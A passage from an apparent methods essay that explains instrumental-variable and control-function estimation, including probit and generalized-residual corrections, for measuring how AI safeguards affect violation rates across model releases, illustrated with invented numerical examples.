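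The instrument Z must be uncorrelated with the unobserved causes U, so Cov(Z,U) = 0. This would fail if Z were a regulation that governments imposed mainly on companies with dangerous models. The covariates must also be uncorrelated with U, which rules out a capability score that the safeguard has changed.

**Exclusion.** The instrument must affect violations only through D. If the outcome equation had an extra term, sZ, this *exclusion restriction* would require s = 0. The restriction is hard to meet here because AI developers tend to adopt precautions together. An event that made a company add both safety training and output filters would violate it if the analyst recorded only the training.

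When either of the last two assumptions fails, the size of the error is easy to calculate. Without covariates, both methods estimate, in a large sample,

b + [s + Cov(Z,U) / Var(Z)] / p

Suppose that in the four-release example Z also lowers violations directly, by 1 point per unit. Then s is −1 and p is 1, so the estimate is −5 instead of −4. Because the error is s divided by p, even a small direct effect causes a large error when the instrument barely moves the safeguard.

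The rival account in the first section is a violation of this kind. In that account, the true effect is −2.5 and the unobserved causes have a covariance of −1.5 with Z, so the formula gives −2.5 − 1.5 = −4. The control function returns −4 whichever account is true, because using it requires the assumption that the rival account is false.

With a single instrument of this sort, the data can't test that assumption. The estimated U for the four releases is −3, 3, −3 and 3, which averages zero at each value of Z, as it must after two-stage least squares. An instrument with many values, or several instruments, would allow more testing. *Machine-Learning-Powered Specification Testing in Linear Instrumental Variable Models* (2025) proposes testing whether an algorithm can predict the leftover errors, which would mean that something in the model is wrong. The tests kept false alarms close to the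 intended rate in simulations with as few as 50 observations. But they would usually miss a linear direct effect of Z, because the regression would absorb it into the estimate of b.

**Correct measurement of D.** The recorded safeguard should equal the one the developer used. Random recording errors unrelated to Z and U do little harm to the estimate of b, because they end up in the residual. Errors related to Z can bias it. Suppose the event behind Z also led companies to report safeguards they already had, adding 2 units to the recorded D of releases 3 and 4. The recorded average would then rise by 4 between the two groups instead of 2, and the estimate would be −8/4 = −2, half the true effect. An analyst needs outside records, such as an audit, to detect such errors.

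Random errors distort the coefficient on the residual. If the safeguard works, they push it upwards, so it can be positive even if developers know nothing that the analyst doesn't.

### Testing whether the correction was needed

If r is zero, the part of the choice that observed causes don't explain is unrelated to the unobserved causes of violations, and ordinary regression needs no correction. The analyst can test whether r is zero with the usual t statistic on the residual's coefficient. Imbens and Wooldridge note that this test needs no adjustment for having estimated the residual, because the estimation error drops out when r is zero.

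The test is closely related to the *Hausman test*, which checks whether ordinary regression and two-stage least squares give answers too far apart to be chance. Hahn, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Some Finite-Sample Results on the Hausman Test*, prove that with one endogenous regressor

coefficient on the residual = (variation in D / variation in the residual) × (ordinary slope − two-stage slope)

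Variation here means the sum of squares that remains after removing what the covariates explain. In the example it is 8 for D and 4 for the residual, so the formula gives 2 × (−2.5 + 4) = 3, as before. Hahn and colleagues also show that the test on the residual rejects at least as often as three common versions of the Hausman test, although the difference disappears in large samples.

A significant result means that the two slopes differ, and hidden risk is only one possible reason. Under the rival account, in which ordinary regression is unbiased and the instrument is invalid, the coefficient would also be 3. The effect might also be nonlinear. *Optimal Linear Instrumental Variables Approximations* (2018) points out that the two methods then estimate different quantities, even when D is exogenous. For instance, if the first few units of safeguard provide most of the benefit, an instrument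 that mainly shifts developers from low to moderate levels will give a steeper slope than ordinary regression.

A null result is even weaker evidence. Suppose an analyst with a few dozen releases estimates r at 3, with a standard error of 2. The t statistic is 1.5, which is not significant at the 5% level, and the confidence interval runs from about −1 to 7. But in the four-release example, an r of 3 made ordinary regression understate the safeguard's effect by more than a third. An analyst who went back to ordinary regression because of the null result would report that understated effect, −2.5.

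Economists have this problem even with much better data. Young (2022), in *Consistency without Inference*, re-examined 1,309 instrumental-variable regressions from 30 papers in leading economics journals. The conventional test on the residual rejected at the 5% level only 38% of the time in the average paper, and between 20% and 33% of the time with methods better suited to small or uneven samples. The two-stage estimates were often very different from the ordinary ones, but too imprecise for the test to detect the difference. In Young's simulations where ordinary regression was biased, the conventional test detected the bias in 32% to 49% of cases, depending on how the errors behaved.

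Fourteen of those 30 papers had, on average, only 20 to 90 independent groups of observations per regression. A typical comparison of AI releases has a sample size in or below that range, and releases from the same developer are not fully independent.

The test's usefulness also depends on the instrument's strength. Doko Tchatoka and Dufour (2017) prove in *Exogeneity tests, incomplete models, weak identification and non-Gaussian distributions* that if the instrument does not shift D at all, tests of this family reject just as often when D is exogenous as when it is endogenous. A null result then provides no evidence about whether D is exogenous. They also construct versions that don't produce too many false alarms when instruments are weak, so a rejection from one of these is more informative than a failure to reject.

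*The Impact of a Hausman Pretest on the Asymptotic Size* (2009) describes a further problem with using the test to choose between the two methods. When analysts keep ordinary regression unless the test rejects it, the test often misses small correlations between D and U that are still large enough to make later significance tests badly wrong. In the worst case, a test that should reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time rejects it almost always. The paper recommends using two-stage least squares whatever the pretest finds, or a method designed for weak instruments if the instrument may be weak. The same advice seems right for safety comparisons, because an analyst who had a good reason to expect hidden risk before running the test still has that reason after a null result.

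### When the effect is a curve

The two methods part company once D enters the outcome equation in a nonlinear way. Suppose that safeguards have diminishing returns, so that an analyst adds a squared term:

Y = a + b₁D + b₂D² + U

Two-stage least squares treats D and D² as two endogenous regressors and needs an instrument for each. The natural choice is Z and Z², which requires assuming that U averages zero at every value of Z and also requires Z to take at least three values. In the four-release example, Z is always −1 or 1, so Z² is always 1 and adds no information. That leaves only two average points, 44% at 4 units and 36% at 6, and infinitely many curves pass through both.

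(Squaring the predicted D and using that in place of D² is a tempting shortcut, but it is not generally valid. The average of D² is larger than the square of the average, by an amount that may change with Z. Wooldridge (2007), in *Control Functions and Related Methods*, warns against the same shortcut in probit models.)

The control function still needs only one residual, so the analyst regresses Y on D, D² and the residual from the original first stage. In the example, subtracting 3 times the residual from each violation rate leaves 48, 40, 40 and 32 at safeguard levels of 3, 5, 5 and 7. These points lie on a straight line with a slope of −4, so the regression correctly estimates coefficients of −4 for D and 0 for D².

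The control function can do this because it assumes more. In the linear case, r was defined so that e would be uncorrelated with V, which was enough. With D² in the equation, e must be unrelated to D² as well, and a lack of correlation with V does not ensure that. Imbens and Wooldridge use the stronger condition

E(U | Z, D) = E(U | V) = rV

where E(U | V) means the average of U among releases with a given V. The condition has two parts. The relationship between U and V must be the same at every value of Z, and it must be a straight line. The usual way to justify the first part is to assume that U and V are independent of Z, which is much stronger than being uncorrelated with it. A rule that set a minimum level of safeguards would probably break this independence, because it would squeeze the differences in V among the developers it covered. The condition also implies that the average D really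 is a linear function of Z, whereas two-stage least squares treats the first stage only as a convenient approximation.

The assumption of a linear relationship between U and V is also doubtful for AI developers. A company that uses far fewer safeguards than expected may be careless, and one that uses far more may have found something alarming. Both could have riskier models than a company that uses about as many as expected, and U would then depend on V² as well as V.

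Guo and Small (2016) explain the effect of the extra assumptions in *Control Function Instrumental Variable Estimation of Nonlinear Causal Effect Models*. They prove that the control function is equivalent to two-stage least squares with an additional instrument, built from the part of D² that neither the residual nor the original instruments explain. The estimates become more precise if this additional instrument is valid, but can stay wrong however large the sample if it isn't.

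Guo and Small measured both possibilities in simulations with 10,000 observations each. The table shows the control function's typical error divided by that of two-stage least squares, so a number below 1 means the control function had the smaller error.

| Simulated setting | Coefficient on D | Coefficient on D² |
|---|---|---|
| Extra assumptions hold | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| First stage leaves out a cubic term in Z | 0.99 | 0.64 |
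| First stage leaves out an exponential term in Z | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Unobserved causes depend on V² | 6.9 | 10.3 |

The gains are large when the assumptions hold, and some remain when the first stage is moderately wrong. But in the last setting, which resembles the mixture of careless and alarmed companies, the control function was off by 13% on average for the coefficient on D and by 55% for the coefficient on D², while two-stage least squares was almost exactly right on average.

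Stringham advises using plain two-stage least squares in the linear case, unless the analyst wants the convenient test on the residual. When the effect is nonlinear, Guo and Small suggest running both methods, comparing them with a Hausman test, and using the control function unless the test rejects it. This worked well in their simulations, where the test detected the V² problem every time. With only a few dozen releases, the test would detect the problem far less often, so an analyst who relied on it would often keep a biased control function. It seems safer to report both estimates and prefer the control function only when outside evidence supports its extra assumptions, such as documents describing how developers set their safeguards.

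Even when the control function improves precision, its estimates may still be too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Guo and Small applied both methods to a survey of 302 people in Burundi to estimate how exposure to violence during the civil war affected their patience. The control function roughly halved the standard errors, from 7.0 to 3.5 for the linear term and from 0.45 to 0.22 for the squared term. All four estimates were still smaller than their standard errors, even though the survey was more than four times the size of Nakao and Takemoto's sample of 72 models.

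## Violation rates and yes-or-no safeguards

A straight line can predict violation rates below 0% or above 100%, which are impossible. In the earlier example, where each unit of safeguard lowered the rate by 4 points from a base of 60%, a model of average risk with 16 units would have a predicted rate of −4%. A safeguard's effect also has to shrink as the rate nears 0%. A measure that removes 20 points from the worst model in Nakao and Takemoto's hospital study cannot remove 20 points from the best, which started at 6.3%.

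*Probit* models replace the line with a curve. The analyst multiplies each explanatory variable by a coefficient, adds the results to get a score called the *index*, and converts the index into a rate with the function Φ. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, so Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%. An extra unit of the index changes the rate most when the rate is around 50% and hardly at all when it is near 0% or 100%. An ordinary probit has a yes-or-no outcome, while a *fractional probit* fits the same curve to a share, such as a violation rate. Nothing about AI models requires this curve, and Imbens and Wooldridge call the probit form "essentially arbitrary" in economics too.

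The control function extends fairly easily to the curve when the safeguard is measured as an amount, but econometricians disagree about whether the method is valid when the safeguard is either present or absent.

### Residuals and predictions in a curved model

In *Limited information estimators and exogeneity tests for simultaneous probit models*, Rivers and Vuong (1988) proposed a two-step procedure for yes-or-no outcomes. In the version that is now common, the analyst regresses D on X and Z as before, saves the residual, and adds it to a probit of Y on D and X. The same steps work for a fractional probit.

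Suppose the violation rate is P = Φ(0.5 − 0.4D + 0.3V), where D is the amount of safeguard a developer chooses and V is equally often −1 and 1. An outside circumstance makes the predicted amount 1 unit for half the developers and 2 units for the other half. Each developer's actual choice, D, is the predicted amount plus V.

| Release | Predicted D | V | D | Index | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
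| 5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 57.9% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 7 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −0.2 | 42.1% |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −0.4 | 34.5% |

The analyst doesn't observe the index but can recover it by applying the inverse of Φ to each rate. Releases 5 and 7 have the same residual, and the index is 0.4 lower with one more unit of safeguard, so the coefficient on D is −0.4. With 2 units instead of none, release 5 would have an index of −0.6. Release 6 has 2 units, a residual 2 higher and an index of 0, so the coefficient on the residual is 0.6/2 = 0.3. Fitting a line to the four index values without the residual would give a coefficient of about −0.16 on D, less than half the size of the true coefficient.

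The probit keeps D and adds the residual, instead of replacing D with its predicted value as two-stage least squares does. *Two-stage residual inclusion estimation* (Terza, Basu and Rathouz, 2008) shows that including the residual gives estimates that approach the truth as the sample grows in a broad class of nonlinear models, while substituting the prediction does not. A later guide with the same main title states that the residual method requires the researcher to have specified both regressions correctly.

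The table shows where substitution goes wrong. Releases with a predicted 1 unit have an average violation rate of 54.0%, and those with a predicted 2 units average 38.3%, so substitution estimates the effect of the second unit at 15.7 points. This is close to the true average effect of 15.1 points only because V's two influences nearly cancel. A higher V means a riskier model and also more safeguards, and its net coefficient is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1.

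If the hidden cause has the opposite sign, developers who use more safeguards than expected have safer models to begin with. The true effect of the second unit is still 15.1 points, but the two averages become 53.1% and 40.7%, a difference of 12.4 points. V's net coefficient is now −0.7, which spreads the releases widely along the curve, and averaging over a wide spread flattens the curve. In a linear model the spread would not matter. Imbens and Wooldridge show that, with normally distributed errors, substitution in a probit recovers the coefficients only up to an unknown positive multiple. A regulator can therefore learn the coefficients' signs and ratios, but not how many points a safeguard removes.

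### Stronger assumptions about hidden causes

In the linear case, the instrument only had to be uncorrelated with U and V. The curve Φ requires a stronger condition, because its average depends on the whole distribution of the hidden causes, not just their mean. If every release in a group has an index of −1, the mean violation rate is 15.9%. If half have an index of 0 and half have −2, the average index is still −1 but the mean rate is 26.1%. An event that made the hidden causes more varied without changing their average would therefore raise the violation rate even if no safeguard changed.

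The standard solution is to assume that V is independent of Z and X, and that among releases with the same V, the remaining hidden causes follow a normal distribution with mean rV and the same variance, τ², whatever Z and X are. Averaging a normal curve over a normal variable gives another normal curve, only flatter:

E(Y | D, X, Z, V) = Φ[(a + bD + cX + rV) / √(1 + τ²)]

This mean is again a probit in D, X and V, so the second step still works, and it estimates each coefficient divided by √(1 + τ²). The violation rates needn't follow any particular distribution around the mean, as long as the analyst uses standard errors that allow for that and for the residual being estimated. One way to get such standard errors is to repeat both steps on many resampled datasets.

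A fall in the price of computing power, like a rule that sets minimum safeguards, would probably break this independence. Rich companies might respond to the lower price by adding a lot of safety training, while struggling ones might add none. Imbens and Wooldridge suggest making the model more flexible by letting the spread vary, or by adding the square of the residual or its product with D. The individual coefficients then no longer have a clear meaning, but the analyst can still calculate the average effect. A sample of 72 or fewer releases would not support many such additions.

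### From a coefficient to an effect on the rate

The coefficient of −0.4 is a change in the index, and the same change in the index can mean very different changes in the rate. To get an effect in percentage points, the analyst uses the *average structural function*, which is the mean violation rate if every release had the same amount of safeguard, d:

ASF(d) = average of Φ(0.5 − 0.4d + 0.3V) over all releases

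| Safeguard given to every release | Rate if V = 1 | Rate if V = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 78.8% | 57.9% | 68.4% |
| 1 unit | 65.5% | 42.1% | 53.8% |
| 5 units | 11.5% | 3.6% | 7.6% |
| 6 units | 5.5% | 1.4% | 3.4% |

The first unit of safeguard lowers the average violation rate by 14.6 points and the sixth by about 4, even though the coefficient is −0.4 throughout. In practice, the analyst averages over the estimated residuals. This average uses the coefficients already divided by √(1 + τ²), so the analyst doesn't need to undo the division.

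A probit coefficient can change even when the effect does not. If V had nothing to do with developers' choices, an analyst could safely leave it out, and the coefficient on D would then be about −0.38 instead of −0.4. The average rates would still be 68.4% and 53.8%. The coefficient differs because, with V in the model, it measures how the index changes among releases with the same V. *A review of instrumental variable estimators for Mendelian randomization*, which covers methods that use genes as instruments, makes the same point about logistic models. Adding the first-stage residual to a logistic model makes the estimate conditional on that residual, whereas adding it to a linear model leaves the estimate unchanged.

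The average structural function at zero units also differs from the mean rate of releases that have no safeguards. The only such release in the example is release 5, at 57.9%, and its developer used no safeguards because the model was one of the safer ones. The 78.8% figure for a risky model with no safeguards comes entirely from extending the fitted curve, since the example contains no such release. An actual analysis would have the same gap in its data if developers never released their riskiest models without safeguards.

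Two analysts can report different averages from the same fitted model. Taylor and Wulff (2026), in *Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models*, mostly use the effect of a small change from each observation's own D and V, which standard software reports after a control-function probit. In their simulation, the two-step estimate was right on average for that effect but differed by 13% from the slope of the average structural function. Analysts should therefore specify which average a published safety estimate refers to.

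### Safeguards that are present or absent

Many safeguard choices are a yes or no, such as whether to add a classifier. An ordinary first-stage residual is then a poor estimate of V, because D can take only two values however strong the developer's reasons were. The usual approach treats the decision as the visible result of a hidden inclination:

the developer adopts the safeguard if m + V > 0, where m = h + pZ + qX

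If V follows a standard normal distribution, the predicted chance of adoption is Φ(m), and the analyst can estimate m with a probit. The analyst never learns V for a given release, but does learn which side of the cutoff it fell on. Adopters have V above −m. The average of V among them is the area under vφ(v) above −m, where φ is the height of the normal curve, divided by the share of developers who adopt. That area equals φ(m), which gives

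average V among adopters = φ(m) / Φ(m)

average V among non-adopters = −φ(m) / [1 − Φ(m)]

This average is called the *generalized residual*. When the predicted chance of adoption is 50%, it is 0.80 for adopters and −0.80 for non-adopters. When the chance is 84%, it is 0.29 for adopters and −1.53 for non-adopters.

An analyst learns more from a surprising choice. If nearly every developer in the same circumstances would have added a classifier, the analyst learns little when a developer adds one, but leaving it out suggests an unusually strong reason. As with an ordinary residual, the analyst doesn't know the reason, which could be reassuring test results or carelessness.

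The residual can also miss private information when a decision was expected. If the first stage accounted for Anthropic's existing plan to protect its next most advanced model, Claude Opus 4 would have a small residual regardless of what outside testers had privately found.

Suppose the violation rate follows the linear model Y = 60 − 20D + 5V, so the safeguard lowers it by 20 points. Half the developers have a 50% chance of adopting the safeguard, and the other half have an 84% chance.

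| Chance of adopting | Rate among adopters | Rate among non-adopters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.0% | 56.0% | −12.0 |
| 84% | 41.4% | 52.4% | −10.9 |

Comparing adopters directly with non-adopters makes the safeguard look little more than half as effective as it is. Regressing Y on D and the generalized residual gives the correct coefficients, −20 and 5.

Two-stage least squares also works here, provided that the two groups differ only in the instrument. The overall average rate is 50.0% in the first group and 43.2% in the second, and a fall of 6.8 points for a rise of 0.34 in the adoption rate again makes the effect −20. This calculation never uses the normal distribution. The generalized residual does, so it gives wrong answers if the probit for adoption is wrong, and Imbens and Wooldridge therefore call it less robust. They describe a compromise, which is to use the predicted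 chance of adoption as an instrument for D. That takes advantage of the probit's shape when the probit is right and does no lasting harm when it is wrong. (The analyst has to use the prediction as an instrument, and not as a replacement for D in the outcome regression.)

### The dispute over yes-or-no choices in curved models

An analyst of AI releases would often want to estimate how a yes-or-no choice, such as adopting a classifier, affects a violation rate, which calls for a curve. In their 2007 notes, Imbens and Wooldridge warned that nobody knew a valid two-step method for this combination, even under strong assumptions about distributions. The Rivers and Vuong procedure requires a residual that is independent of Z, which a yes-or-no choice can't have. The possible values of an ordinary residual depend on the chance of adoption, which varies with Z. They are 0.16 and −0.84 when the chance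 is 84%, but 0.5 and −0.5 when it is 50%.

The warning about yes-or-no safeguards also applies to counts, such as the number of rounds of outside testing, and to amounts that are zero for many developers. A share strictly between 0 and 1, such as the proportion of conversations a company monitors, is easier to handle because the analyst can transform it into an unbounded variable and use an ordinary residual.

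The generalized residual does not fully solve the problem, because it is only an average of V. Adopters with an 84% predicted chance of adopting all have a residual of 0.29, though their values of V range from −1 upwards. The average is enough for a linear equation, but a nonlinear one depends on the whole distribution. Among adopters, the hidden causes are no longer normally distributed, and their spread depends on the predicted chance of adopting.

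By 2015 Wooldridge had become more accepting of the control-function approach to these models, calling it "more controversial" but writing that "approximate solutions are available". His argument for the generalized residual, as Taylor and Wulff present it, directly assumes that the hidden causes of the outcome depend on D, X and Z only through that residual, and that the outcome follows a probit curve once the residual is included. This assumption neither implies nor follows from joint normality of the hidden causes.

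Taylor and Wulff measured how much the difference matters by generating data in which the hidden causes of the choice and the outcome were jointly normal. They used 400,000 observations so that chance would have little effect on the results. The two-step estimate of the effect was too small by 2.7% when the correlation between the hidden causes was 0.3, by 11.6% at 0.5 and by 50.6% at 0.8. They also tried a *bivariate probit*, which assumes joint normality and estimates the equations for the choice and the outcome together by maximum likelihood. Its estimates were within 0.4% of the true effect. When they instead generated data that satisfied Wooldridge's assumption exactly, the two-step method was right on average and the bivariate probit overstated the effect by 13%.

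Nobody knows the correlation for AI developers. If private findings explain only a modest part of both the choice and the violations, the error from using the generalized residual would be small compared with the sampling error from a few dozen releases. The first error becomes serious when hidden risk strongly affects both the choice and the violations, and those are the cases where an analyst most needs a correction.

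Two commands in the statistics package Stata treat yes-or-no choices differently. The newer one, *cfprobit*, accepts a yes-or-no choice and adds its generalized residual. Its manual gives an example about fictional students who join a study-skills programme. The manual for the older command, *ivprobit*, warns that its estimators are not appropriate for discrete choices. *Debiasing Functionals of Conditional Distributions* (2026) derives a correction for first-step error that also applies to discrete choices, but its interpretation of V as the hidden part of the choice still relies on a continuous choice.

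Joint maximum likelihood is the main alternative if the analyst is willing to assume normality. In a 2008 revision of their notes, Imbens and Wooldridge say it may approximate average effects usefully even if the assumed distribution is somewhat wrong. But ordinary bivariate probit software requires a yes-or-no outcome, and a violation rate is a share. The analyst could use an outcome such as whether a release stays under a regulator's limit, but this discards information. The analyst could also treat each test response as a separate outcome, but this doesn't add independent releases.

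Linear two-stage least squares avoids the dispute by ignoring the curve. Imbens and Wooldridge say that it seems to estimate average effects well in many applications. It can also give impossible answers. Taylor and Wulff re-examined a study of American pupils, 93% of whom finished high school, in which having Catholic parents served as the instrument for attending a Catholic school. Two-stage least squares put the effect of a Catholic school at 15.3 percentage points. Added to the graduation rate of everyone else, that would make more than 100%. The bivariate probit and the generalized-residual method gave 7.3 and 7.5 points. (The instrument itself is probably invalid, so none of these numbers is a good estimate of what Catholic schools do.)

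One explanation for such gaps is that two-stage least squares estimates the effect for those whose choice the instrument changed. Basu, Coe and Chapman (2018), in *2SLS versus 2SRI*, simulated yes-or-no outcomes and choices of varying rarity, and found that two-stage least squares was consistent for this narrower effect but biased for the average effect over everyone. For AI releases, the narrower effect might be more useful. A regulator considering a mandate wants to know what the safeguard does for developers who would otherwise skip it, and an instrument that resembles the mandate would shift much the same developers.

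Agreement between the two probit methods is not strong evidence that either is right. Taylor and Wulff used data on 394,840 American mothers to estimate how a third child affects the chance that the mother works for pay, with whether her first two children were the same sex as the instrument. The bivariate probit estimated a fall of 21.1 percentage points and the generalized-residual method 21.3, compared with 11.7 for two-stage least squares. When they added twin births as another instrument, the bivariate probit estimate dropped to 12.6, while the two-stage least squares estimate dropped only to 9.0. Taylor and Wulff conclude that the 21-point figure should not be read as the average effect.

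With few releases and a yes-or-no safeguard, linear two-stage least squares seems the better starting point because it estimates a clearly defined quantity and needs no assumption about the shape of V. A probit correction is worth reporting alongside it, particularly when violation rates are close to 0% or 100%, where a linear model fits worst.

### Correction without an instrument

When the safeguard is measured as an amount and the first stage is linear, an analyst who has no instrument discovers the problem immediately, because the residual is an exact linear combination of D and X and the software cannot estimate the second regression. With a yes-or-no safeguard, the software produces an estimate even without an instrument, because the generalized residual is a nonlinear function of X and so is never an exact linear combination of the two.

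The last example shows what such an estimate depends on. Suppose the groups with 50% and 84% chances of adoption differ in model size, an ordinary covariate that may affect violations directly. The analyst can no longer learn anything from the difference between the groups' overall averages, because size might explain all of it. Only the two differences between adopters and non-adopters remain, −12.0 and −10.9 points. Each equals the safeguard's effect, b, plus r times the gap in average V between adopters and non-adopters. For a normal distribution that gap is 1.60 when the chance of adoption is 50% and 1.81 when it is 84%:

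−12.0 = b + 1.60r

−10.9 = b + 1.81r

Solving these (with unrounded figures) gives the correct values, r = 5 and b = −20. But the whole correction, from about −12 to −20, comes from a discrepancy of 1.1 points between two groups. If the second difference had been −11.5 instead of −10.9, the estimated effect would be about −16. A safeguard that worked slightly less well on larger models would also produce such a discrepancy, even with no hidden risk.

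The result also depends on V having a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If V were uniformly distributed, with every value in a range equally likely, the gap in average V between adopters and non-adopters would be the same at every chance of adoption. The two equations would then have identical right-hand sides, and no amount of data could separate b from r. Nobody can observe V to check whether it is normal or uniform, so an estimate obtained this way is *identified by functional form*, meaning that it comes from the curve the analyst assumed.

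The bivariate probit has the same weakness. Taylor and Wulff cite work showing that its identification can fail without an excluded instrument and that its estimated average effect is sensitive to the assumed joint distribution. Howe's attempt to correct benchmark tables without a counterpart to Z probably had the same problem.

Studies in other fields often pay too little attention to the instrument. *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (Henningsen, Low and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines for agricultural economists, criticises studies that use two-stage least squares or *endogenous switching regression* without properly justifying their instruments. Switching regression adds generalized residuals to separate equations for adopters and non-adopters, so software can estimate it without an excluded instrument and still report ordinary-looking standard errors. Readers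 of a safety comparison that uses one of these methods should look for a variable that is in the adoption equation but not in the outcome equation. If there isn't one, the correction comes from the assumed shape of V.

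## Effects that differ between models and choices with several hidden causes

A filter for dangerous biology questions does more good on a model that knows a lot of biology than on one that knows little. A developer can discover this by testing and then use the filter where it helps most. The corrections so far allow hidden causes to raise or lower a release's violation rate, but they assume the safeguard has the same coefficient in every release. They also represent all of a developer's private reasons with a single variable, V, which is harder to justify when the safeguard's effect differs between releases.

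### When developers use a safeguard where it works best

Let B be the effect of one more unit of safeguard on a particular release, and let b be the average of B over all releases. Covariates are left out to keep the equations short:

Y = a + BD + U

D = h + pZ + V

Suppose that both B and U move in a straight line with V, whatever the value of Z:

E(B | Z, V) = b + tV

E(U | Z, V) = rV

If t is negative, developers use more of the safeguard on models where it lowers violations more. Putting these averages into the outcome equation gives

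E(Y | D, Z) = a + bD + rV + tVD

The analyst therefore regresses Y on D, the first-stage residual, and the residual multiplied by D. Imbens and Wooldridge credit this procedure to Garen (1984). V averages zero, so the coefficient on D is the average effect over all releases, including those whose developers used very little of the safeguard.

In this invented example, two kinds of model are equally common. The violation rate is 57 − 2D for the first kind and 63 − 6D for the second, so each unit of safeguard (D) removes 2 points for the first and 6 for the second. Developers know which kind they have and choose D = 5 + Z + V, where V is −1 for the first kind and 1 for the second.

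| Release | Z | V | D | Effect of one unit | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 51 |
| 10 | −1 | 1 | 5 | −6 | 33 |
| 11 | 1 | −1 | 5 | −2 | 47 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 7 | −6 | 21 |

The average effect is −4, but ordinary regression gives −7.5, which is larger in magnitude than the effect in any of the four releases. Release 12 has more units than the others and a larger effect per unit, but the regression attributes its whole difference from the other releases to the extra units. Garen's regression gives coefficients of −4 on D, 3 on the residual and −2 on their product.

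Two-stage least squares also gets −4 here. The average violation rate falls from 42% to 34% as average D rises from 4 to 6. To see when this works, take the average of Y at a given value of Z:

E(Y | Z) = a + b E(D | Z) + Cov(B, D | Z)

The last term measures how closely developers match the safeguard to the models that benefit from it. If the term is the same at every value of Z, it only shifts the intercept, and two-stage least squares estimates b. In the example, the term is −2 in both groups.

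Imbens and Wooldridge point out that Garen's assumptions would rarely hold unless this condition did too. Garen's method also requires the two straight-line relationships with V, so it gives up some robustness for precision, as the control function does with curved effects. But it estimates t, which two-stage least squares does not. A regulator might care more about t than b, because a rule that forced reluctant developers to add safeguards would mostly affect releases like 9 and 11, where each unit removes 2 points rather than 4.

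Some of the variation in B may come from things the analyst can observe, such as model size. The analyst can then subtract the average size from each model's size, multiply the result by D, and add this product to the regression. Subtracting the average keeps the coefficient on D equal to the average effect.

### Ranks instead of residuals

A developer that weighs costs against benefits will often break the condition for two-stage least squares. Suppose it values each point off the violation rate at 1, and D units of safeguard cost pD²/2, where p now stands for the price of computing power. It adds safeguards until the cost of one more unit equals the benefit, so D equals the size of the effect divided by p. Suppose also that there are the same two kinds of model, and that the price is 1 for half the developers and 2/3 for the rest.

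| Release | Price | D | Residual | Rank within price group | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 2 | −2 | lower | 53 |
| 14 | 1 | 6 | 2 | upper | 27 |
| 15 | 2/3 | 3 | −3 | lower | 51 |
| 16 | 2/3 | 9 | 3 | upper | 9 |

The lower price raises D by 1 unit for models that benefit little and by 3 for models that benefit a lot. Safeguards and benefits are then more closely matched at the lower price, and two-stage least squares gives −5. Garen's regression gives about −4.4 because it treats a residual of 2 at the high price and a residual of 3 at the low price as different, although both come from the same kind of model.

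The ranks do line up, since releases 13 and 15 are both the lower choice in their group. Comparing those two gives −2 per unit, and comparing releases 14 and 16 gives −6. Their average is −4, which is correct.

Imbens and Newey (2009), in *Identification and Estimation of Triangular Simultaneous Equations Models Without Additivity*, prove a general version of this. Their control variable is

V = F(D | Z)

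which is the share of releases facing the same instrument value whose developers chose D or less. Suppose a single hidden cause, K, lies behind the choice, so that D = f(Z, K), and that D always rises with K. Among releases with the same Z, one has a lower D than another exactly when it has a lower K. If K is also independent of Z, a given rank corresponds to the same K at every Z. When the analyst holds the rank fixed, D changes only because Z does.

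The average structural function then comes from averaging over ranks:

ASF(d) = average of E(Y | D = d, V = v) over all v from 0 to 1

This formula does not require any relationship to be linear, and it allows any number of hidden causes to affect the violation rate. The restrictions are on the choice. The instrument must be jointly independent of all the hidden causes, and one hidden cause alone must determine the order of the choices. D must also be strictly increasing in that cause, which again rules out yes-or-no safeguards.

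In practice the analyst has to estimate the ranks. *Semiparametric Estimation of Structural Functions in Nonseparable Triangular Models* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and colleagues, 2019) does this with quantile regressions, which predict chosen percentiles of D instead of its average. It then relates the outcome to D, a transformed rank and the product of D and that transformed rank, much as Garen did with the residual. With 72 releases split between two instrument values, each release would be ranked against only about 35 others.

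### Overlap, and what a coarse instrument can identify

The averaging formula also requires every rank to occur at every level of D, which isn't true in the price example. Only upper-rank models have nine units, and their violation rate is 9%. Nobody has observed a lower-rank model with nine units. Its rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the average at nine units could be anything from 4.5% to 54.5%. (The true figure is 24%.) Imbens and Newey derive bounds for cases where this overlap requirement fails. For violation rates, each 10% of ranks missing at some level of D widens the bounds by 10 percentage points.

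Newey and Stouli (2019) explain in *Control Variables, Discrete Instruments, and Identification of Structural Functions* that full overlap is impossible when the instrument takes only a few values. A rule that either applies to a developer or doesn't, for example, gives at most two ranks at any level of D. They show that even a two-valued instrument is enough if the analyst restricts the regression of Y on D and V in one of two ways. Either the effect of D is a straight line at each rank, with a slope that can vary flexibly across ranks, or the rank enters as a straight line and the effect of D can be a flexible curve. The first restriction made the price example work, because two points at each rank were enough to draw a line. The second would not have worked there, since no level of D appears at two ranks.

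Florens, Heckman and colleagues (2008), in *Identification of Treatment Effects Using Control Functions*, had already shown that an analyst can do without full overlap by assuming that the outcome is a polynomial in D with coefficients that vary between cases. *Identification of treatment effects under limited exogenous variation* (2025) continues this line of work. All of these results rely on the assumed shape where data are missing. An analyst who extends the straight line in the price example to nine units for the less responsive model gets 39%, which is right only because the effect in that invented example is linear.

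Newey and Stouli tested coarse instruments on survey data from 1,655 British couples. They estimated how the shares of spending on food and leisure change with total spending, using the household head's earnings as the instrument. They then grouped earnings into 15, 5, 3 or 2 values. The estimates stayed close to those from the full instrument, and differed most when earnings had two values and only 6% of households were in the smaller group. This is encouraging for instruments such as a rule that covers only some developers, although even that smaller group had about 100 households.

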